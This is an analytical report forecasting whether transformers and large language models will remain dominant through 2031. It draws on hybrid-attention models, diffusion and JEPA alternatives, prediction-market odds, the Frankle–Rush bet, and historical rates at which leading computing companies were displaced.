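Another developer has confirmed part of it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes experiments that replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores rose by about two to six percentage points in mathematics and by five on MMLU-Pro. This supports choosing KDA over Gated DeltaNet, its closest rival, but the experiments did not compare hybrids with full attention.

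Kimi K3 showed that the design also works at much larger scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost sixty times as many as Kimi Linear had nine months earlier. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, and 24 of its 93 layers have full attention, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, put its cache at 27 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 105 gigabytes if every layer used the same full attention.

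On 16 July 2026, hours after its launch, Kimi K3 topped WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by different models without knowing which model built each. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes this as the first time an open model had beaten every closed one on a blind coding test. WebDev Arena measures only one skill, and a model's rank there depends on its training data as well as its architecture. Still, the result shows that a model with mostly linear attention can compete with the best models.

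| Model | Date | Parameters (active per token) | Layers with full attention | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba (AI21) | 2024 | 52 billion (12 billion) | 1 in 8 | Three times the throughput of Mixtral, a transformer |
| Nemotron-H (Nvidia) | 2025 | 56 billion (all) | 10, alongside 54 Mamba layers | Up to three times as fast as similar transformers |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 80 billion (3 billion) | 1 in 4 | Over ten times the throughput of an older 32-billion model on long texts |
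| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | October 2025 | 48 billion (3 billion) | 1 in 4 | 51.0 to 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, up to six times as fast |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 24 of 93 | First place on WebDev Arena at launch |
| AliceAI Foundation | November 2026 | 80 billion (3 billion) | 1 in 4 | KDA better than Gated DeltaNet |

The speed figures aren't comparable, since each developer chose its own baseline model and text length. Much of Alibaba's speed gain, for example, comes from the mixture of experts, because the older model used all 32 billion of its parameters for every token. Alibaba seems to be continuing this line of models, since *FlashQLA* (2026), a paper on running Gated DeltaNet across many processors, cites an August 2026 company report on the design of Qwen3.8-Next.

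MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, went in the opposite direction. Its M1 model, released in June 2025, was a hybrid with full attention in one layer out of eight. Its next model, M2, went back to full attention in every layer that October. The company said its hybrid had done well on standard tests but had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Kimi K3 is much larger than M1 and uses a higher share of full attention and a better memory rule, so M1's weaknesses may not carry over. But MiniMax's experience is a reason not to rely too much on a few benchmark scores.

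Moonshot has since changed the remaining attention layers as well. K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026, keeps all 69 KDA layers but uses sparse attention in the 24 layers that had full attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's version of sparse attention, in which a small scoring step that takes little compute scores all earlier tokens and selects a limited number, and the model computes attention only over those. The scoring step still compares every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation still grows quadratically, but it is much smaller.

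Kimi K3 is still a transformer under the broad definition chosen for the December 2031 test, even though about three quarters of its layers don't use the 2017 form of attention. Nemotron-H is harder to classify. Engineers don't usually call its Mamba layers attention, but Gu and Dao's result means the distinction is partly one of terminology.

### Writing by filling in blanks

Diffusion language models change the order in which a model writes. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write an answer, the model starts with only blanks. It predicts all of them at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions, blanks out the others and repeats the process. It might finish a thousand-token answer in a hundred rounds, where an ordinary model needs a thousand steps.

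Filling in several tokens per round is faster but lowers quality, because the model chooses each token separately. If both "New York" and "San Francisco" would fit two neighbouring blanks, it may produce "San York". Using more rounds makes such clashes rarer but takes longer. Each round also processes the whole answer again, and the model can't reuse stored keys and values as simply as an ordinary language model does, because the text on both sides of each token keeps changing.

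Dubach reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matches Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. It also did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on reversal tasks. Ordinary language models that have learned a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other. A model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides has this problem less.

Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, announced in May 2025, generated 1,479 tokens a second. In Google's own tests, it roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, then one of the company's smallest models, on several coding benchmarks. But it answered only 40.4% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 56.5% for Flash-Lite. Its speed is useful for editing code, but its scores were far below the best at the time.

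Diffusion language models also keep much of today's technique. LLaDA is a transformer in which each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and it is still trained to predict text. If diffusion models replaced autoregressive ones by May 2028, LeCun's 2023 forecast about autoregressive models would largely come true, but large language models and transformers would both still be in use.

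### What the closed laboratories don't disclose

Most of the evidence on hybrids comes from companies that publish their models' weights, because anyone can then read the list of layers. The makers of the leading closed models publish far less. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI called it a transformer-style model but withheld its size and architectural details. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer without giving a full layer list. Anthropic's long model reports mostly cover safety and capability tests.

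According to Dubach, a survey by Fichtl and colleagues found no non-transformers among the ten best models on each major benchmark. This is good evidence against a complete break with attention, but weaker evidence about hybrids. For closed models, the researchers had to rely on what developers had made public, and a company could reasonably call a model with some linear attention a transformer.

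Outsiders can look for clues to a closed model's architecture in how its price and speed change with the length of the text. But faster chips, a smaller model or sparse attention could produce the same pattern as a hybrid. So the leading closed models may all use full attention, or some may already be hybrids. If the five best systems in December 2031 are closed, the test will depend on their developers disclosing whether attention still does most of the mixing between tokens.

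### How large was the transformer's own gain?

One way to judge a possible successor is to compare its advantage over the transformer with the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, its recurrent predecessor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the transformer's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training computation has a gain of 10.

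They trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and measured how quickly each kind improved with more computation. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. From fitted curves, they estimated a gain of about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017 and extrapolated to 352 at those of 2023.

By contrast, the changes to the transformer after 2017 that they tested, such as better ways of encoding word order, gave small gains that stayed about the same at every scale. The move from LSTMs to transformers made up 72%, on a logarithmic scale, of the improvement in training efficiency up to 2023 that they could account for.

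The exact size of the gain is much less certain. The figure of 352 comes from extending a line far beyond the models the researchers trained, and a small error in its slope would change the result a lot. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might narrow the gap. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly recurrent, and found a median gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a gain of 60, which is above that interval.

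The known training advantages of hybrids are much smaller. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure includes the effects of a sparser mixture of experts and better training data. Even if the whole gain came from the new layers, it would be about a third of the smallest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer.

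Training is only part of the cost, however. Hybrids save the most when a model is running, and a sixfold increase in speed on very long texts could justify changing the design even if training costs stayed the same. So far, hybrids have been a moderate improvement that developers can adopt one layer at a time, without giving up their data, software or training methods.

Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that an advantage that grows with scale may look small in a small experiment. A method could even do worse than the transformer in small models and better in large ones. Laboratories may therefore overlook a successor because nobody has paid for a large enough trial. MiniMax's experience with M1 shows the opposite risk, that a promising method develops problems as it is scaled up. Both risks make a large trial of an unfamiliar design hard to justify.

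### The Frankle–Rush bet

In 2022, Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one would. The bet was still open in November 2026.

Rush took his side partly because of S4, an early state-space model that Gu helped develop. He explained his reasoning in an October 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. While preparing a talk on five years of transformers, he had concluded that nothing important about their core structure had changed. He also wanted to believe that a small lab could still invent something radically new. The host, Chris Potts, agreed that it would be remarkable if the transformer turned out to be the best possible design.

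But even then Rush expected to lose. Training the largest models takes years of planning, he said, so labs avoid major changes even when a better architecture may exist. He also described a loop in which chip makers build hardware for transformers, which makes transformers more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. He thought this might be bad in the long run but could be the fastest way to larger models in the short term.

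Kimi K3 supports both sides of that argument. Moonshot made a major change in a very large model within four years of Rush's remarks. But it had first tried KDA in a model about a sixtieth of the size, and it kept attention in a quarter of the layers.

The terms of the bet don't specify how to classify such a model. A trader on Manifold reported that Rush told them mixtures of experts count as transformers if the experts do. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but the discussion never produced a clear rule. In 2022, Rush was also unsure how to classify a diffusion model built mostly from self-attention, and said he would have to talk to Frankle about it.

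Forecasters have given quite different odds on similar questions. The table restates each one as the chance that transformers stay on top.

| Question | Date of the odds | Chance for transformers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: the Frankle–Rush bet | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold: the same | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |
| Metaculus: most language benchmarks, 1 January 2027 | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
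| Metaculus: the same | 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus: the same | November 2025 | 98% | 19 |

Manifold's traders use play money, and many may not bother to correct a price when they wouldn't profit until 2027. The vague wording of Manifold's question probably matters too, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the Metaculus question doesn't define a transformer either. So few people answered the Metaculus question that one or two confident forecasters could also have moved its figure a long way.

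A clearer resolution rule seems to raise the odds given to transformers. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counted any model still recognisable as a modified transformer. A "no" required a break as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. In December 2025 its 70 traders gave transformers a 97% chance of still being state of the art. The date was only weeks away, which also helps explain their confidence.

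Two Manifold questions extend a year further. *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15% in April 2026, with six traders. The other, on whether the most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 will use a transformer-like architecture, stood at 63% in September 2025, with ten traders. To count, the model must have multi-head self-attention at its core, and one person decides whether it does. Both questions have too few traders for their forecasts to be very reliable.

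Frankle will very probably win. Transformers with full attention and hybrids with some attention hold most of the top places, as far as outsiders can tell, and no design without attention has come close. Rush's best remaining chance is that hybrids lead most benchmarks on 1 January and Frankle agrees that they are no longer "Transformer-like".

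## Could another approach replace large language models by 2031?

The case for replacing language models starts from their weaknesses. They don't learn from their work after release, they need far more text than a person does to learn a language, and they often misjudge what will happen in the physical world. Several research programmes address these weaknesses, and one has produced a model that can control robot arms. But no system built without a language model has publicly matched language models in all three of programming, mathematics and office work, and some of the alternatives work well when added to a language model.

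### What language models still do badly

A panel of 24 researchers examined the state of the field in 2024 and 2025 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, their main complaints are that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, and lack the organised memory of particular events that people have.

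Developers fix a language model's weights before they release it. The model can still use the text in front of it, and a program can save notes for later sessions, but neither changes the weights. Simply continuing to train the model doesn't work well. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small model could absorb short passages and then answer questions without seeing them. It got 32.7% right before any extra training and 33.5% after training directly on the passages. When the model first learned to rewrite the passages into better training material, its score rose to 47.0%. However, it increasingly forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

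People also learn from far less material than language models do. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Kimi Linear, a model of moderate size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. But a trained model can learn some new rules from a few examples. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC in 2019 to test this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 the company's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, but the test puzzles were new. Later models have done even better, so the remaining gap is mostly in the amount of data needed for initial training.

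AI models still had a weak understanding of the physical world in 2025. One test, MVP, shows a model two nearly identical videos and asks the same question about both. The right answers differ, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Guessing scores 25% and people score about 93%. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) reported in *V-JEPA 2* that their system scored 44.5%, the best result at the time for language models of about 8 billion parameters. That is far below the human score, though larger models may do better.

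LeCun attributes the physical gap to training on text. According to Dina, he argued in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has often supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, that comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each has received slightly less data. The comparison overstates how much information the child receives, because neighbouring moments of vision are almost identical. It also doesn't show that anyone has found a way to make a machine learn as efficiently as a child. LeCun's group trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times what a four-year-old has seen.

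### Predicting representations instead of pixels

V-JEPA 2 is the best-known example of LeCun's proposed alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns by predicting an abstract representation of the hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels.

Suppose the hidden part is the next frame of a video, and a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right. If a network is trained to minimise the squared error in each pixel, its average error is lowest when it draws a faint leaf in both places. It also uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict. A JEPA predicts a summary of the hidden part, and the summary can leave the leaf out. Language models don't have this problem, because they can give every possible next word its own probability. So LeCun's case against predicting pixels doesn't by itself show that predicting text is a mistake.

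*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the training objective for a JEPA that takes account of actions. An encoder E converts the current observation o into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network g does the same for the action a. A predictor P combines them and estimates the embedding of the next observation. Training minimises the average of

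‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. The second term, R, blocks a shortcut, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a robot hand slides along a rail. A good encoder might represent a picture of the hand at 2 centimetres by the number 2, and the predictor could learn that a movement of +1 leads to 3. But an encoder could also eliminate prediction error by taking the shortcut of giving every picture the number 0, since the next embedding would then always be 0 too. Researchers call this collapse. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the resulting representations as useless. If the goal were to reach 5 centimetres, the collapsed encoder, unlike the good one, would not show that moving from 2 to 3 brings the hand closer, because it would put every position at distance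 0 from the goal.

V-JEPA 2 instead avoids collapse by taking its prediction targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Training doesn't directly adjust the copy to make the targets easier to predict.

Assran and colleagues first trained it to predict the embeddings of hidden patches of ordinary videos from the visible patches. They then froze the encoder, which had about a billion parameters, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of the arm's movements. To control a robot, the system receives a picture of the goal and predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements. It keeps the sequences predicted to end closest to the goal, samples new ones around them and repeats this several times. The robot makes only the first movement of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and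 plans again.

The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tasks, the hand got within 4 centimetres of its target. Meta reported a success rate of 65% to 80% for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them elsewhere, based on a small number of trials. AAAI (2025) had argued in its panel report that passively watching video can't teach an agent how to act. V-JEPA 2 fits that view because it needed data on actions, but it needed only a little after training on video.

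People still did part of the planning in these tests. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the hand grasping the object, the object near its destination and the final goal. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels. A pick-and-place task allowed 18 steps, so planning could take nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with the pixel model. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) identifies this repeated search over actions as the method's drawback.

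Newer versions need much less computing power. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a model with 15 million parameters that trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Its training objective has only two parts, a prediction error and a term that pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution. The model planned up to 48 times as fast as models that rely on large pre-trained networks and was competitive with them on a range of simulated control tasks. That is good progress in efficiency, but the tasks are far simpler than most of what people ask language models to do. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (January 2026) still called the results of planning with JEPAs "promising yet still limited".

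If the best general-purpose systems were built around a JEPA, the technique claim would be true, because a JEPA doesn't begin by learning to predict text. Those systems might still use transformers. V-JEPA 2's encoder and both its predictors are transformers, and the robot predictor is also autoregressive, feeding its own output back in to predict several steps ahead. Errors can build up this way, much as LeCun said they do in language models. Assran and colleagues reduce the problem by training on two-step predictions and taking a new picture after every movement.

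Researchers are also combining the two methods. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model to get the MVP score. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) argues for using V-JEPA 2 in vision-language-action models, which usually extend a language model to control a robot. In its tests, V-JEPA 2's representations recorded the positions of the arm and relevant objects more precisely than those of two widely used image encoders. Combining the methods fits LeCun's current proposal, which still uses language models for the work they do well.

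### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, propose a different remedy in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems will soon have learned most of what human text can teach them, and that to go further, systems should learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this idea.

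Reinforcement learning gives such an agent a way to learn without anyone supplying the right answer. In one standard method, the agent keeps an estimate V of how much future reward it can expect from each situation. After an action takes it from situation s to situation s′ and brings a reward r, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here γ (gamma) is the weight given to later rewards and α (alpha) sets the size of the update. Suppose an agent that manages a greenhouse values the present situation at 6. It waters the plants, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation it values at 8. With γ at 0.9, this result suggests that the first situation was worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. With α at 0.1, the agent raises its estimate from 6 to 6.22. It can repeat this update after every action for as long as it runs.

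Silver and Sutton want the rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as exam results for a teaching agent or carbon dioxide levels for one working on the climate. An agent could then keep learning after release, but useful feedback can be slow and expensive to collect. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, whereas nobody can run a school year or a drug trial millions of times. A simulator could be run that often, but its accuracy depends on the knowledge used to build it.

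Their main example of success is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more through trial and error, with a program checking each one. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took days to solve some of them.

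AlphaProof included a pre-trained language model, so it was not a complete break with that approach. A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Reinforcement learning was important to these systems too. Silver and Sutton seem right that experience can take AI beyond human examples, but in mathematics, AI laboratories got this benefit by starting with a language model.

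Sutton doubts this is the right starting point. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models have no goal in the world and so no standard for judging which actions are right. An agent that learned everything from experience, without first training on text, would be a real replacement. But it would have to learn by trial and error much of what language models learn from text before release. A laboratory could avoid that extra learning by training a model on text first and letting it learn from experience afterwards, but this would count as extending language models under the technique claim.

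### Byrnes's brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects the replacement to be a method that nobody has discovered yet. In 2025, he noted that no AI system could found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue on its own. People can do this without help from any other kind of intelligence, so he argued that some learning algorithm must be capable of it.

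Byrnes thinks most of the ability comes from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times, and he believes it learns almost everything from scratch. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which must also describe the rest of the body. He concludes from this that the algorithm is fairly simple and that researchers have missed it because it is hard to find, as some short mathematical proofs are. He expects that language models will never reach the same level, whatever developers add to them.

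His other estimates are more extreme. He guesses that the right method could reach human level on something like one gaming graphics card, after training with less than a thousandth of the computation used for the largest language models of 2022. He also expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years, possibly much less. If that is right, the usual delay before a new method takes over would hardly matter.

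Even so, Byrnes doesn't predict this by 2031. His usual estimate is "probably 5 to 25 years", and he is sceptical that it will take less than five. If we spread the probability evenly over his range, from about mid-2030 to mid-2050, only about 7.5% falls before the end of 2031. His estimate is much less precise than that, but the calculation shows how someone can be confident that language models will be replaced and still think it probably won't happen within five years.

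Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, replied that weaker versions of a new method should arrive first. Developers could combine these with language models, and making them efficient would take time and a lot of computing power. He pointed out that the core of modern language models is also simple enough to explain in about thirty pages, yet they took years of research to develop. Another commenter added that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful on their own.

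Byrnes answered that a brain-like system might have no abilities beyond those of language models until it was almost complete. He compared language models to earlier Go programs, which played fairly well before AlphaGo far surpassed them. Greenblatt noted that this analogy implies that language models will automate a substantial share of human work before being surpassed. AlphaGo also kept the older programs' tree search, which further weakens the analogy. A successor to language models might likewise keep a large part of today's systems.

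Other commenters disagreed about what the brain shows. One thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that AI lacks something closer to the brain's deeper structures, which would suggest adding parts to a language model. Another noted that Mamba and similar designs match transformers without clearly beating them, and took this as a sign that most progress comes from scale. Someone replied that all these designs may share the same limitation, since developers train them in much the same way. That objection seems fair, because the comparison changes the architecture but not the training on text.

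The existence of the cortex, which Byrnes cites, is good evidence that better learning methods are possible, but weak evidence about when someone will find one. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without agreeing on how the cortex works. But experiments are getting cheaper. One commenter estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. On such grounds alone, the commenter put the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than about 25%, which at a constant rate means no more than about 13% within five.

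### Is a reasoning model still a language model?

All these alternatives are less urgent because language models keep improving. Reasoning training has produced some of the largest recent gains. In early 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek applied it to a pre-trained language model without first showing the model worked examples, and accuracy on a demanding school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek did not change the network's design or its initial training on text.

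Even when such gains come from reinforcement learning, the system is still built around a language model, as it is when the model uses the outside tools that Marcus counts as symbolic components. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end could object that reinforcement learning is a different technique. They would be partly right, because a model that has learned to reason by trial and error no longer just imitates text, and LeCun and Marcus deserve some credit if it overcomes weaknesses they identified. But if every major improvement counted as a replacement, developers would already have replaced language models several times since 2020.

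The test chosen for December 2031 would sort the main possibilities as follows.

| The best systems of 2031 | Language models still central? | Built from transformers? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with far more reasoning training than today | Yes | Probably |
| Language models whose weights keep changing after release | Yes | Probably |
| A language model for most tasks, with a JEPA for robots | Yes | Yes, if the JEPA resembles V-JEPA 2 |
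| A JEPA that does the planning, with a language model to phrase the answers | No | Yes, if it resembles V-JEPA 2 |
| An agent that learned from experience without first training on text | No | Unknown |
| A brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects | No | Probably not |

The approaches in the first two rows can build on existing language models, and laboratories are already working on both. They could also provide much of the ability to learn after release that current models lack, which would remove one of the main reasons to look for a successor. Scott Alexander's rule is that laboratories take up a new paradigm when the old one stops improving, so continued progress would also make a switch less likely. A rival would have to outperform models that are still improving, although the transformer's arrival in translation showed that a sudden replacement can happen even during rapid progress.

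### What the AAAI survey asked

In a survey from the AAAI panel's report, 76% of those who answered the question said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. People often cite this result as evidence that experts expect language models to fail.

The survey had 475 respondents. According to AAAI, about 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may well describe only part of the sample. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76% would be about 200 people at the first response rate or 110 at the second. Those who chose to answer may also have had stronger views than the rest.

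AAAI's members work on many kinds of AI besides neural networks, and their answers reflect this. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. It's unclear what half of a system means here, but many of these researchers seem closer to Marcus's view than to LeCun's. The question about scaling covered all current approaches, which in early 2025 already included JEPAs and reinforcement learning, so a sceptical answer did not imply support for either.

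More importantly, the survey question was about the limits of current methods, not their replacement. Language models could fall short of general intelligence and still be the best tool for programming, research and office work in 2031. They could also reach general intelligence and then be replaced, because a model that capable might help design its successor. The survey didn't give a deadline either, so its 76% figure is of very little use for forecasting the next five years.

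### AI systems that do AI research

Any forecast based on the past could be wrong if AI helps find its own successor. The eleven replacements counted earlier imply a 26% chance of another within five years if the rate stays constant. If AI systems doubled the speed of the whole process of replacement, that chance would rise to 46%, and if they tripled it, to 60%.

However, it is a strong assumption that AI would double the speed of the whole process. Suppose a new method needs two years to go from its first paper to taking the lead, with one year for ideas and programming and one for training runs and tests. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and left the second unchanged, the total would fall from 24 months to a little over 13, so the process would be less than twice as fast.

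Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows the same effect in practice. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. In 2025 the company said AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened overall training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve found this improvement to the existing method because a computer could measure it quickly. Testing an unfamiliar method is much harder to automate if its advantage appears only at large scale.

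Claims that AI speeds up research also need independent checks. In a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers did 246 programming tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the measured slowdown is a poor guide to present tools. The developers' misjudgement is a better reason for caution, because laboratories often rely on staff judgements to estimate how much AI speeds up their work.

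Byrnes expects language models to remain useful research tools rather than become independent researchers. Some commenters disagreed, arguing that language models good enough to transform the world could also find a better method. If they are right, a sudden change late in the five-year window is more likely than the historical rate suggests. But automated researchers could also improve language models, and would probably start there because the code, data and tests already exist. Faster research therefore raises the chance of discovering a successor more than the chance of that successor replacing language models.

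### The hardware lottery

Existing chips also favour existing methods. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better in principle. Her main example is neural networks, which for decades ran too slowly on ordinary processors. In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 machines (16,000 processor cores in total) to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, another group trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games.

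Today's chips suit the large matrix multiplications that transformers need, and Rush's worry that transformers and chips reinforce each other is a version of Hooker's argument. Because the chips, software and trained staff are already in place, the next language model is cheaper and less risky than the first large version of something else. The money companies have already spent is no reason in itself to stay with language models, since they can't get it back by doing so.

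The size of this advantage depends on the rival. A method that needed new chips would have little chance of leading by 2031, because designing and manufacturing them at scale takes years. JEPAs don't face that obstacle, since they run the same matrix multiplications on the same chips as large language models. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest encoder at full resolution would take roughly 60 years on a single graphics chip. They cut this to about an eighth by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training, so a thousand chips could finish in about three days. The leading laboratories have far more chips than that and could run a much larger trial if they thought it worthwhile.

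The results so far don't make an overwhelming case for JEPA. Increasing its encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5 percentage points to its average score on six recognition tests. More data, longer training and higher resolution brought the total gain to 4 points and the final score to 88.2%. These are useful improvements in recognising images and actions, but they don't show whether a larger JEPA would learn to program or reason. Byrnes's method would escape the hardware lottery if it really ran on one gaming card, because a small group could develop it without persuading a large laboratory to pay for a trial.

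## How often have leading computing companies been displaced by newcomers?

Leading computing companies lose first place fairly often, but almost never to a company less than five years old. Across ten computing markets since 1951, a different company led five years later in 23% of cases. The new leader had been founded during those five years in only two of 379 cases, about 0.5%.

### Ten markets and one rule

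The count applies the rule for the December 2031 company claim to past markets, comparing the market leader at the end of one year with the leader five years later. For example, the leader in personal computers changed from IBM at the end of 1992 to Compaq at the end of 1997, but Compaq was not a newcomer because it was founded in 1982.

In each market, a window starts at the end of every year from when the market first had a clear leader until 2020. For minicomputers, the record stops in 1988 because IBM launched a rival line that year and the market's boundaries became unclear. A former leader's brief return to first place doesn't count as a change. Market researchers often disagree by a year or two about when the leader changed, so the dates are approximate.

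| Market and first year | Measure | First leader | Later leaders: year in front (year founded) | Windows with a different leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes, 1951 | Sales | Remington Rand | IBM 1955 (1911) | 4 of 70 |
| Disk drives, 1956 | Revenue, including drives for makers' own computers | IBM | Seagate 1996 (1979), Western Digital 2013 (1970), Seagate again 2019 | 15 of 65 |
| Minicomputers, 1965 | Sales | Digital Equipment | None | 0 of 19 |
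| Personal computers, 1975 | Sales | MITS | Tandy 1977 (1919), Apple 1981 (1976), IBM 1983 (1911), Compaq 1994 (1982), Dell 2001 (1984), HP 2007 (1939), Lenovo 2013 (1984) | 28 of 46 |
| Desktop operating systems, 1977 | Share of business machines | Digital Research | Microsoft 1983 (1975) | 5 of 44 |
| Mobile phones, 1983 | Units | Motorola | Nokia 1998 (1865), Samsung 2012 (1969), Apple 2023 (1976) | 13 of 38 |
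| Web browsers, 1993 | Share of use | Mosaic, from the University of Illinois | Netscape 1995 (1994), Microsoft 1998 (1975), Google 2012 (1998) | 10 of 28 |
| Web search, 1995 | Share of searches | Yahoo | Google 2002 (1998) | 5 of 26 |
| 3D graphics chips, 1996 | Units | S3 | ATI 1998 (1985), Nvidia 2000 (1993) | 4 of 25 |
| Social networks, 2003 | Visitors | Friendster | MySpace 2004 (inside an existing company), Facebook 2008 (2004) | 5 of 18 |

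Of the 379 windows, 89 (23%) end with a different leader. The rate is also 23% when each market has equal weight, and it rises to 28% without mainframes, which have the longest record and one of the most stable. Because the windows overlap, the 89 come from only 23 changes of leader. The median new leader was 17 years old when it reached first place.

The two newcomers are Google in search and Facebook in social networks. Because the count is so small, it depends heavily on which dates are used. If Google took the lead in 2003 instead of 2002, as some American figures suggest, only Facebook remains. Starting the browser market in 1990, when Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first browser, would add three windows that began before Netscape existed and ended with it in the lead. Apple would also count as a newcomer if it already led in personal computers in 1980, as it did by some estimates. If all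 these choices are made in newcomers' favor, they win six of 382 windows, still under 2%.

### Young markets change leaders more often

| Age of the market when the window starts | Windows | Different leader five years later | Newcomer in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under ten years | 100 | 36 (36%) | 2 (2%) |
| Ten years or more | 279 | 53 (19%) | 0 |

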